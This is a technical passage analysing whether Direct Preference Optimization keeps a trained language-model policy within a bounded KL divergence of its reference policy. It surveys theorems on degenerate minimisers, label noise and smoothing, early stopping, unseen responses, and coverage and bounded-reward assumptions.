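Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimisers of the DPO loss include policies that give nearly all their probability to responses that are not in the data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum only if the gap on every pair goes to infinity, whatever β is. This happens when the rejected responses lose all their probability and every preferred response keeps some, however little. The rest can go to responses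 that are not in the data.

These assumptions are more realistic than they look. A language model may have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs, and most pairs are labelled only once or a few times. But the theorem shows only that such minimisers exist, not that training reaches them. With one pair and a separate parameter for each response, for example, gradient descent from the reference policy would make the preferred response more likely.

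To show that training can make the preferred response less likely, Fisch and colleagues analyse a model that ignores word order and gives each word a single score. Suppose people prefer "the cat sat" to "the cat lay". Training raises the score of "sat", lowers that of "lay", and leaves the scores of "the" and "cat" unchanged. Eventually "sat" takes almost all the probability at every position, so the model nearly always produces "sat sat sat" and almost never produces the preferred sentence. The decline is fastest when the two responses are similar, because the words they share lose probability to the few that distinguish them.

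Real language models take earlier words into account, so we shouldn't expect this exact failure in them. But the example shows how shared parameters can turn a harmless-looking preference into a large change. It also shows that the cap on reverse KL described above no longer applies. A real reference model would assign "sat sat sat" a much lower probability than "the cat sat", so reverse KL could exceed log(1/π_ref(y_w)).

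### Does noise in the labels help?

Defenders of DPO can reply that real preferences are noisy. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found 20% to 40% of labels to be incorrect or ambiguous. Theorists often make a similar assumption. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and some R_max, so no true preference can be certain and the bound on π* is finite.

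This protects the ideal optimum, but not the minimiser on a finite dataset. If one label in five is wrong and each pair has one label, minimising the loss still requires an infinite gap on every pair, in the wrong direction for a fifth of them. A network large enough to memorise every label can approach those gaps without limit. Noise helps only if the model can't fit all the labels at once. When similar pairs have conflicting labels and the network has to treat them alike, widening the gap on one pair raises the loss on another, so the minimiser can be finite.

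Some datasets also have no noise in their preferences. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) applies DPO to synthetic choices that are deterministic by design. The preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come close to this, because the preferred response always comes from the larger of two models.

Other theoretical work excludes the problem by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that some policy attains the minimum of the loss. Yang and colleagues use the training loss to bound how far a trained policy is from the best policy in its class, but they require preferences that are not too close to certain. These assumptions are reasonable for proving other results, but they leave Azar and colleagues' objection unanswered.

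### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the loss so that it has a finite minimiser. Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε)·log σ(βρ) − ε·log σ(−βρ)

This is the average loss on a pair for which a share ε of the labels point the other way, so it is lowest at

ρ = (1/β)·log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target gap is 22 nats, the same as for the 9-to-1 split. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that smoothing subtracts ε from the weight DPO gives each pair in the gradient. The weight reaches zero at the target gap and is negative beyond it, so training shrinks any larger gap.

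Smoothing makes β matter again, since doubling β halves the target gap. But a finite gap can still be large. A gap of 22 nats changes the odds by a factor of 3.5 billion. Asadi and colleagues also show that smoothed DPO and IPO fix only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can go to zero while the ratio stays at its target value.

Smoothing may also reduce performance. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for smoothed DPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.99 for their own method, robust DPO. Robust DPO corrects the loss for the expected share of flipped labels, which adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight. The weight therefore never approaches zero, and the loss on a single label falls without limit as the gap grows. Chowdhury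 and colleagues avoid this in their theoretical guarantee by assuming that the network's outputs are bounded. The method with the strongest push to widen gaps did best in this test, so good performance under noise is not evidence that a model has stayed close to its reference.

### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training long before the gap becomes extreme. In the two-response example, plain gradient descent needs about ten times as many steps for each further tenfold cut in the loss. Fisch and colleagues write that β can limit how quickly training approaches the degenerate solution, but can't change which solution it approaches.

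The effect on speed can be enormous. At the same learning rate, reaching a gap of 46 nats in that example takes about 10¹⁶ times as many steps at β = 1 as at β = 0.1. A larger β can therefore keep a trained model closer to its reference even though it has no effect on the minimiser, which fits the measurements of Asadi and colleagues, who found less divergence at larger β. (Adam, a common optimiser for language models, enlarges its steps when gradients shrink, so the difference would be smaller in practice.)

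Early stopping keeps the gap finite but doesn't restore the guarantee of R/β, because the divergence now depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of steps, none of which appear in that bound. No single stopping point suits every pair, either. In Fisch and colleagues' word-score model, pairs of similar responses degenerate early, so a developer who stops in time for them may undertrain the model on the rest.

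Azar and colleagues think that incomplete fitting also explains why this problem is less severe in RLHF. Its reward model would need infinite rewards to fit labels that look certain perfectly, but developers regularise it, and in practice it underfits. The policy then trains on moderate rewards, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. But the difference is one of degree, because *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted preferences that converge to 100% as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models too.

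## The second case for no: responses the data never show

Azar and colleagues' objection would mostly not apply if every pair had many labels, because each gap would then usually have a finite target. But the DPO loss would still place no direct limit on responses outside the data, because it depends on a policy only through the gaps between the log-ratios of paired responses. This second objection applies even when labels are noisy, rewards are finite and the data on each pair are unlimited.

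### Different policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of about 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹², and the data compare only y₁ with y₂. Now take a policy that gives y₁ and y₂ 0.05 each and y₃ the remaining 0.9. The log-ratios of y₁ and y₂ have both fallen by 2.3, so the gap between them is still zero. This policy therefore has exactly the same loss as the reference policy, for every β and for any set of labels. Its reverse KL is

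0.1·log(0.05/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/10⁻¹²) ≈ −0.23 + 24.77 ≈ 24.5 nats

Each further thousandfold cut in π_ref(y₃) adds 6.2 nats, without limit. Forward KL is only 2.3 nats.

The same construction works for any dataset. If we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and share out the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, every gap stays the same, and so does the loss. IPO, SLiC and label smoothing use the same gaps, so their losses don't change either. The RLHF objective does penalise this divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the policy described above is 2.45.

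Real datasets omit far more responses than this example does. Most prompts come with a single pair, and each response in it might have a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ or less, so nearly all of the reference policy's probability is on responses outside the data. In principle, a policy could leave the probabilities of the two paired responses unchanged and move all the remaining probability onto one string of gibberish. If that string has 20 tokens, each with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴, the reverse KL is 184 nats, but the loss is still log 2, its value at the start of training. The loss also does not directly limit the policy's responses to prompts that are missing from the data.

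### An early construction, and its weaknesses

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this freedom to argue that DPO is less constrained than RLHF. Their theorem is that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

The second half uses a reference policy that gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which y₁ beats y₂. If a policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is lowest whenever b = 0 and a > 0, so a policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the loss. That policy is never optimal for RLHF, because giving y₃ any probability above 0 makes the KL penalty infinite.

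Song and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the example. It treats a preference as certain, and it lets DPO make arbitrarily large errors in the rewards it learns.

The contrast with RLHF also depends on π_ref(y₃) being exactly zero. If it is positive, every policy is the ideal optimum for its own implicit rewards, so an unrestricted reward model could lead RLHF to the same policy as DPO. The reward for y₃ need not be extreme. With π_ref(y₃) = 10⁻¹² and β = 0.1, RLHF would give y₃ nine times the probability of y₁ if the reward model scored y₃ 2.9 higher than y₁.

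### The impossibility result

Song and colleagues' own result avoids the two weaknesses they identify. They make three assumptions.

- The true rewards are bounded, so no preference is certain.
- The reference policy gives some response zero probability.
- DPO has learned accurate rewards on the data distribution, which they take to be π_ref. Averaged over responses from π_ref, the squared difference between the implicit reward and the true reward is at most ε. (The implicit reward here includes the constant β·log Z.)

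They prove that a policy can satisfy all of this and still have infinite reverse KL, which makes its score on the RLHF objective minus infinity.

The proof again uses three responses, with π_ref(y₃) = 0. The ideal optimum π* therefore divides all its probability between y₁ and y₂. Now choose a policy whose implicit reward is too low by √ε for both of them:

β·log(π(yᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ)) + β·log Z = r(yᵢ) − √ε, for i = 1 and 2

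The average squared error is exactly ε, as the assumption allows. Comparing this with the formula for π* gives

π(yᵢ) = π*(yᵢ)·exp(−√ε/β)

The probabilities of y₁ and y₂ now add up to exp(−√ε/β), which is less than one. The remaining 1 − exp(−√ε/β) must go to y₃, and any positive probability on y₃ makes the reverse KL infinite.

The leak can be large even when the error is small. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the leak is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63, although the error in each reward is only 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 would move a preference from 50% to just 52.5%. Because both rewards are too low by the same amount, the policy still predicts the preference between y₁ and y₂ perfectly, and its DPO loss is as low as possible.

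In this construction a larger β reduces the leak, to about 0.10 at β = 1. But this is only because Song and colleagues assume that the implicit rewards have the right absolute level. DPO's loss cannot ensure this, since it depends only on the differences between rewards. Without that assumption, the leak could be any amount below 1 at any β, even with no error in the predicted preferences.

This result is consistent with the theorem that π* is the only minimiser of the DPO loss, because that theorem requires comparisons that link every response. Song and colleagues describe the equivalence of DPO and RLHF as folklore that depends on implicit rewards being right for every response. They argue that supervised learning can at most be expected to make those rewards accurate on average over the distribution that produced the data.

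### IPO and forward KL

IPO's finite target does not help here. Song and colleagues assume that IPO has found the exact minimum of its loss on unlimited data, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. That minimum fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. If people prefer y₁ 80% of the time and τ = 0.1, the two win rates differ by 0.3, so the log-ratios should differ by 3 nats and the ratio should be about 20 to 1. A policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79 satisfies this as well as one that never gives y₃. (Song and colleagues print a different formula for the ratio, because they count each pair in one order only, but their argument works with either.)

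Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that training on a fixed dataset can produce bad policies that have a low loss but choose responses outside the data.

Forward KL can be arbitrarily large too. Song and colleagues consider a response that the reference policy gives with probability 1/n⁴. They set its implicit reward too high by n and make all the other implicit rewards exact. The average squared error is then 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But the excess reward multiplies the odds of this response by exp(n/β), so for large n the response gets almost all the probability. Forward KL is then at least roughly n/β − 4·log n. At β = 0.1 and n = 10, the average squared error is 0.01 and forward KL is at least about 91 nats. At n = 100, the error falls to 0.0001 and forward KL rises to at least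 980 nats.

The two proofs make slightly different assumptions. In the reverse KL proof, the constant β·log Z comes from π*, but in the forward KL proof it comes from the trained policy, and the one large error inflates it. Under the stricter assumption that the constant comes from π*, the average of log(π*/π) over responses from π_ref could not exceed √ε/β. Forward KL would then be at most (R + √ε)/β, where R is the reward range. The DPO loss ignores the constant, so this bound gives no protection in practice. Reverse KL is still the more fragile of the two, because it can be infinite even under the stricter assumption.

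### Does the result apply to language models?

Strictly speaking, reverse KL is finite for language models when responses have limited length, because these models use a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive probabilities that add up to one.

The construction still works when y₃ has a very small reference probability. Suppose π_ref(y₃) = 10⁻¹² and all three responses have the same true reward, so π* equals π_ref. The table shows what happens when the policy underestimates the rewards of y₁ and y₂ by √ε and gives the probability they lose to y₃.

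| Squared error ε | β | Probability of y₃ | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The implicit reward of y₃ is badly wrong in the first row, but y₃ is so rare under the reference policy that this error adds less than 10⁻¹¹ to the average squared error. The reverse KL of π* is zero here, so the policy in the first row is 16.8 nats further from the reference than the target it is supposed to approximate. A smaller π_ref(y₃) would make this gap larger. The reverse KL is therefore now finite rather than infinite, but it still has no useful upper limit.

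Some theorists exclude such policies by definition. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum, but only among policies that can give exactly the same responses as the data distribution. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) also considers only policies that share the reference policy's set of possible responses. Song and colleagues' counterexample uses a policy outside both classes, so it doesn't contradict these results.

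This convention is reasonable in a theorem about unlimited data, but a developer can't rely on it. A language model gives every response some probability, so it belongs to Azar and colleagues' class only if the data distribution also gives every response some probability. It may do so, but a finite dataset drawn from it contains only a few of the possible responses, and the proof needs all of them to appear in the loss.

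### Where training moves the probability

The results so far show that policies far from the reference can have a low loss, but not that training reaches them. Training starts at the reference policy, and the loss does not directly reward moving probability to y₃, so any such movement has to be a side effect of fitting the pairs.

Xu and colleagues looked for this side effect in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses. They trained a small neural network on preferences that covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of some unseen responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. RLHF gave a low probability to the unseen responses they highlighted and learned the best policy, although its reward model had also overrated some unseen responses. DPO's error was modest, since a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 contributes only about 0.17 nats to reverse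 KL, far less than in the constructions above.

Song and colleagues ran a larger test with 500 responses and no prompt. They drew each response's reward at random between −10 and 10 and generated 10,000 comparisons among half the responses. Their policy treated every response independently, so the data carried no information about the other half. Over 5,000 training steps, the average probability of the unseen responses rose. Song and colleagues call this undesirable because those responses could be arbitrarily bad.

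This result is hard to explain. Plain gradient descent can't produce it if the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score per response and starts out uniform. Each step raises the preferred response's score by as much as it lowers the rejected one's, so the average score of the seen responses stays the same. The scores of the unseen responses don't change either. For a given average, the sum of the exponentials of the seen responses' scores is smallest when those scores are equal, as they are at the start. Training can therefore only increase the seen responses' share of the probability.

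Something else in the setup must have caused the rise, possibly the formula that Song and colleagues print for the policies in a related experiment. That formula divides each score by the sum of the scores without taking exponentials first. Under it, a step usually lowers the probability of the rejected response by more than it raises that of the preferred one, and the difference goes to the unseen responses.

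Unseen responses can also gain probability under an ordinary softmax if the reference policy is not uniform. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a probability of 98%, and the preferred response and an unseen one 1% each. By the time gradient descent has made the two seen responses equally likely, the unseen one has risen to 4.8%. With further training, almost all the probability moves to the preferred response.

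In a real language model, training on one pair also affects other responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and built preference data from five correct and five incorrect ones. They left out the response the model was most likely to give before DPO. They conclude that when DPO lowers the probabilities of the training responses, the probability of the omitted response can rise.

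*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises related research on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from the other options to the one the model is already most confident in. This is nearly the opposite of the constructions above, in which the probability goes to a response that the reference policy almost never gives. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.2 has a reverse KL of only 1.6 nats, although its forward KL can be enormous. The squeezing effect is only partly reassuring, because it depends on the confidence of the model in training, which may come to favour different responses from the reference policy.

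Other evidence shows that the training responses lose probability, but not which responses gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declines during DPO training, and attributes this to the form of the loss as well as the fixed dataset. Other responses must gain whatever these lose, but the amount may be tiny. If two long responses start with a combined probability of 10⁻²⁰, they can't lose more than that, even if their log-probabilities fall a long way.

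A decline in the probability of the preferred responses alone is also weak evidence of a problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) repeat an argument based on the common practice of training π_ref on the preferred responses before DPO. If those responses then resemble samples from π_ref, their average log-ratio is approximately minus the forward KL, so it is negative as soon as the policy moves away from π_ref. Song and colleagues doubt the premise because they think it is more natural for π_ref to generate both responses in a pair. Despite repeating the argument, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that quality eventually declined as training continued, which they attribute to the loss leaving too much unconstrained.

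### When an unseen response is the right one

Moving probability to an unseen response is sometimes correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, each with two numerical features: (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃. Both the true reward and the policy's score are weighted sums of these features. The reference policy is uniform, and the data contain only comparisons of y₁ with y₂.

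Song and colleagues print the weights as 10 and 1, which makes the unseen y₃ the worst response, so the example fails. It works with weights of 1 and 10, which give y₁, y₂ and y₃ rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. People then prefer y₂ to y₁ 98.9% of the time. To fit that rate, DPO has to learn a reward for y₂ that is 4.5 higher than the reward for y₁. Because the features of y₂ lie halfway between those of y₁ and y₃, the policy can only represent this by also making the reward for y₃ 4.5 higher than the reward for y₂. At β = 1, the trained policy produces y₃ 98.9% of the time, up from 33%, and both responses in the data become less likely.

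This policy is exactly π*, so the R/β bound from the case for yes applies to it. Its reverse KL is about 1.0 nats, and the bound is 9. The policy cannot change the score of y₃ alone, so it can no longer move probability to y₃ without changing the loss.

Song and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 100 responses, each with 16 features. They chose 50 responses that excluded the best one but whose features varied in every direction, and generated 10,000 comparisons among them. Both DPO and RLHF made the preferred responses in the data less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely. The researchers acknowledge that the best response is not guaranteed to become more likely. A small error could shift the probability to another response with almost the same features, although the resulting policy would still be nearly optimal.

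The example works because the true rewards follow the same formula as the policy's scores. Fisch and colleagues' word-score model, which ends up producing "sat sat sat", extrapolates in the same way, with word counts as its features. If people judged sentences by adding up a score for each word, "sat sat sat" would be an excellent response. A language model's extrapolation is far more sophisticated, but the DPO loss can't show whether it matches what people prefer, because the loss includes none of the responses where the two might differ.

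## What must be assumed before a bound can be proved

Theorists can rule out the runaway policies of the last two sections by adding assumptions. An assumption is useful to a developer only if the developer can check it on a real language model and it gives a bound small enough to matter. Most of the assumptions below fail at least one of these tests.

### A floor on the reference probabilities

The least demanding assumption is that π_ref gives every response a probability of at least q. Reverse KL is the average of log π(y|x) plus the average of log(1/π_ref(y|x)), both over responses from π. The first average is never positive and the second is at most log(1/q), so

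KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ log(1/q)

A language model meets this condition if its responses have limited length and every token has a minimum probability. In one experiment, Song and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens. If every token has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, every such summary has a probability of at least q = 10⁻³¹⁸, and the bound is 732 nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a developer can guarantee the minimum of 10⁻⁶ per token by replacing the reference model's choice with a random token 5% of the time.

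The bound holds for any policy, even one trained to produce gibberish, so it doesn't show that DPO keeps a model close to its reference. It also covers only reverse KL. Bounding forward KL would require a lower bound on the trained policy's probabilities, and DPO pushes some of those down.

The floor does help with auditing a finished model. The main danger in estimating reverse KL from samples is missing a rare response with an enormous log-ratio, and the floor caps every log-ratio at 732. Suppose a developer draws n prompts, samples one response to each from the trained model, and averages the log-ratios, counting negative ones as zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true reverse KL (averaged over prompts) is, with 95% confidence, at most this average plus 732·√(log(20)/(2n)). The margin is 9 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.9 nats for a million. Counting negative values as zero adds less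 than 0.4 nats on average. This bound can be computed only after training, and it works equally well for any training method.

### Global coverage

Song and colleagues' counterexample fails if no policy can give any response much more often than π_ref does. Their global coverage assumption is that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most C for every response and every policy in the class. Reverse KL is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most log C.

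Song and colleagues also prove that if the implicit rewards have an average squared error of at most ε, as in the counterexample, the policy's score on the RLHF objective is within a constant times C√ε of the best possible score.

- The shortfall is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from π* and a response from the DPO policy.
- Each of those responses is at most C times as likely as under π_ref. Averaging the squared error over pairs from π_ref instead therefore changes it by a factor of at most C². For such pairs, the average squared error is at most 2ε.

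The shortfall is therefore at most C√(2ε). It also equals β·KL(π‖π*), by the formula for J(π) in the first section. Since the log-ratio of π* never exceeds R/β, the two results combine into a bound on the distance from the reference policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (R + C√(2ε))/β

As the error shrinks, this approaches R/β, the bound on DPO's target policy π*. So with coverage and accurate rewards, the guarantee on π* also applies to the policy that DPO finds.

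The difficulty is the size of C. If the class includes, for every response, a policy that always gives that response, then every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/C. Global coverage is then the same assumption as the floor. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) points out this requirement and suggests it may be unnecessarily restrictive. In the 53-token example, C is 10³¹⁸ and log C is 732. The combined bound is even more demanding because it uses C rather than log C. At β = 0.1, its error term would fall below one nat only if ε were below about 10⁻⁶³⁸.

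A real network cannot represent every policy, so its C may be smaller, but finding that C would mean searching over all possible weights and responses. When another model wrote the training responses, as with Olmo 3, the rewards are accurate on that model's responses. C then has to compare the trained policy with that model, so log C limits the divergence from that model instead of from π_ref.

### Weaker kinds of coverage

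*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) replaces the largest ratio with the average ratio over responses from the policy. This loses nothing for our purposes, because an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. However, its guarantee for DPO depends on the largest such average in the policy class. The estimation error also contains the factor e^(4R_max), where R_max bounds the rewards, and this factor is about 500 million at R_max = 5. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) attributes this kind of exponential dependence to the Bradley–Terry model, not to a weakness in the proof. When one response wins almost every comparison, the labels carry little information about how much better it is.

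Some results need the data to cover only the best policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with any target policy that the data cover. Unlike DPO, the algorithm is deliberately pessimistic about responses with little data, and Song and colleagues consider it computationally intractable.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains how to estimate coverage from data. If there are only a few possible responses, one can count how often each occurs. If rewards are linear, one can compute how far a response's features lie outside the range of those in the data. Counting does not work for language models because their long responses almost never repeat. The linear calculation is feasible, but it is informative only if a response's reward is a weighted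 sum of the chosen features.

Song and colleagues also define local coverage, which limits the ratio only for policies within a given reverse KL divergence of π_ref. They use it for RLHF, where other arguments establish that the policy is within that distance. Assuming local coverage doesn't help prove that DPO stays close to π_ref, because the assumption applies only to policies that are already close.

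Local coverage is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. Song and colleagues observe that a policy with a reverse KL of ε_kl can still have a ratio as large as exp(ε_kl/π(y|x)). In the 53-token example, a policy that gives the least likely response 1.4% of the time and otherwise behaves like π_ref has a reverse KL of only about 10 nats, but its ratio for that response is about 10³¹⁶. Limiting the divergence to 10 nats therefore reduces the worst ratio by a factor of only about 70. Song and colleagues accept that the constant can be large, but assume that it is reasonably small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, likewise stress that coverage "remains a separate assumption" even when an algorithm enforces a limit on reverse KL.

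*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* adds a version of the assumption for policies within a given forward KL, and this version is even harder to satisfy. The policy that adopts C in the first section has a forward KL of 0.7 nats, but its probability of giving C is 5 × 10¹⁹ times the reference policy's.

### Bounded implicit rewards

Suppose that the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V. Then

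KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ V/β

This is the R/β bound from the case for yes, with V in place of R. It applies because every policy is the ideal optimum for its own implicit rewards. For the same reason, the forward KL bound and the quadratic bound also hold with V in place of R.

The assumption limits the log-ratio of every response, and reverse KL is the average log-ratio, so the assumption alone bounds the reverse KL. The argument doesn't depend on the DPO loss, the labels or the optimiser.

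Theorists nevertheless make this assumption often. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* calls it common and compares it to the standard reinforcement learning assumption that estimates of future reward are bounded. *LatentCP-DPO* requires the comparison scores of every policy in its class to lie between −B and B, which limits the loss on a pair to log(1 + e^B). *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) assumes the DPO score lies between a and b, and its error bound grows exponentially with b − a until it levels off. In these analyses, the assumption keeps the loss finite, so the average loss on a sample is a reliable guide to the average on new data.

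Whether an assumption is enough to bound reverse KL depends on which responses it covers. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) begins by bounding the gap between log-ratios for pairs that the data-generating process can produce. That alone does not bound reverse KL. The policy in the last section gave 90% of its probability to an unseen response, yet its gap was zero on the only pair in the data.

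For their main theorem, Agarwal and colleagues assume instead that the log-probability of every response is limited in size under every policy. This bounds reverse KL, but only because it reintroduces the floor on each response's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e⁵⁷³ possible sequences of 53 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of about e⁻⁵⁷³ or less. The limit therefore can't be lower than about 573 nats. The theorem bounds the trained policy's divergence from a target policy, not from the reference.

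A developer cannot establish the maximum log-ratio by sampling responses, however many they measure. If 10,000 responses from the trained model all stay within some limit, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of its responses exceed it. The developer could instead enforce the limit, but in DPO that would mean changing the algorithm. Song and colleagues note that RLHF developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas for DPO there is "no natural function class" of policies with bounded implicit rewards.

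### Log-linear policies

In one family of policies, bounded implicit rewards come for free. A log-linear policy describes each response by a list of numerical features ψ(x,y), scores it by the weighted sum θ·ψ(x,y), and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Suppose the feature vectors have length at most 1, the weight vector θ has length at most B, and the reference policy belongs to the same family with weights θ₀. The log-ratios of two responses then differ by at most 2‖θ − θ₀‖, where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance between the weights. By the linear and quadratic bounds,

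KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ≤ 2‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 4B, and also KL(π_θ‖π_ref) ≤ ½‖θ − θ₀‖² ≤ 2B²

Neither β nor the data appears here. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same reasoning to bound the DPO loss.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove what DPO achieves in this setting with a finite number of pairs, n. They assume that the true reward is linear and lies between 0 and 1, and that the family contains π*. With enough data, the DPO minimiser's shortfall on the RLHF objective is, with high probability, of order

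Λd/(βn) + βλΛB²

where d is the number of features and λ is a small positive constant. Λ measures how well the pairs cover the features. It is large when the two responses in each pair hardly differ in some direction, and a developer can compute it from the data.

Dividing the shortfall by β gives the divergence from π*, and π* is within 1/β nats of the reference policy. The minimiser's reverse KL from the reference policy is therefore at most 1/β plus terms of order Λd/(β²n) and λΛB². This is close to the theorem a developer would want, since it applies to finite data and tightens with more data, but it is far too loose for a language model. With seven billion weights, each counted as a feature, and 60,000 pairs, d/n is above 100,000, and at β = 0.1 dividing by β² multiplies it by another 100. Nika and colleagues remark that language models usually have more parameters than training examples.

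The limit B is essential because, with one label per pair, the loss can otherwise keep falling as the weights grow. Nika and colleagues therefore analyse a version of gradient descent that brings the weights back to length B whenever they exceed it, which ordinary DPO does not do. Their bound on the squared distance to the minimiser is multiplied by 1 − β/n at each step. With n = 60,000 pairs and β = 0.1, reducing the bound by a factor of e would take about 600,000 steps, each using the entire dataset.

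If a developer trains only the final layer of a language model, the distribution over each next token is log-linear in the trained weights. The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so the quadratic bound can be applied to each token and the results added. If training changes no token's score by more than 0.1, each token adds at most 0.005 nats, or 0.27 nats over 53 tokens. If scores can change by 1, the bound for the same response rises to 26.5 nats. Many models normalise the inputs to the final layer, which limits the size of those inputs, so the developer could compute this bound from the weights alone. However, developers usually train much more than the final layer, and a language model is not log-linear in all its weights.

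### A policy class that contains the target

If the network can't represent π*, DPO produces a compromise that fits the most frequent pairs best. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows how bad this compromise can be, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Its example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. At β = 1, DPO fits the reward difference of 1 between them by setting θ to about 1, with the following results.

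| | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| π* | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 | 0.27 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 | 0.27 |

In this example, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward, yet its policy is exactly as far from the reference policy as π* is. Global coverage holds, because no policy can give a response more than three times as often as the reference does. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* therefore concludes that global coverage is not sufficient for a good policy. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem, which also requires accurate implicit rewards. Here the implicit rewards have an average squared error of 2, even after adding the constant that minimises it.

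The compromise can also be far from the reference policy. Suppose π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of about 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The policy can only multiply these probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(100θ), respectively, and rescale them. With β = 1 and unlimited pairs drawn from π_ref, almost every informative comparison is between y₁ and y₂, so DPO sets θ to almost exactly 1. That multiplies the odds of y₃ relative to y₁ by e¹⁰⁰, and the policy gives y₃ almost every time. Its reverse KL is 46 nats, although R/β is 1. Comparisons with y₃ do appear in the data, but too rarely to influence the compromise. The R/β guarantee can therefore fail when the class omits π*, even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data eventually reach every response.

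A proof in the appendix of *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* suggests another bound, which does not need the class to contain π*. The class contains the reference policy, whose loss is log 2, so the minimiser's loss on unlimited data is at most log 2. Consider a pair that makes up a share w of all comparisons, in which the less popular response wins with probability u. If the implicit rewards in this pair differ by V, the pair adds at least w·u·V to the loss. Therefore

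V ≤ log(2)/(w·u)

If the data include a comparison of every pair of responses, the largest of these limits holds for all pairs, and reverse KL is at most that limit divided by β. This bound applies to any policy whose loss on unlimited data is at most log 2, even if training has not found the minimum. But the limit is enormous when some pairs are rare. In the example with y₃, the limit is about 10²⁰ nats, and a language model has pairs far rarer than those in the example.

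(The same proof goes on to infer that the weights move by at most a multiple of 1/β. This does not follow, because networks with very different weights can represent the same policy.)

### Limits on the training run

A short run with small steps can't move the weights very far, which suggests a bound on the trained model itself. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a limit on the distance between the initial and final weights, but they do not convert that limit into a bound on KL divergence.

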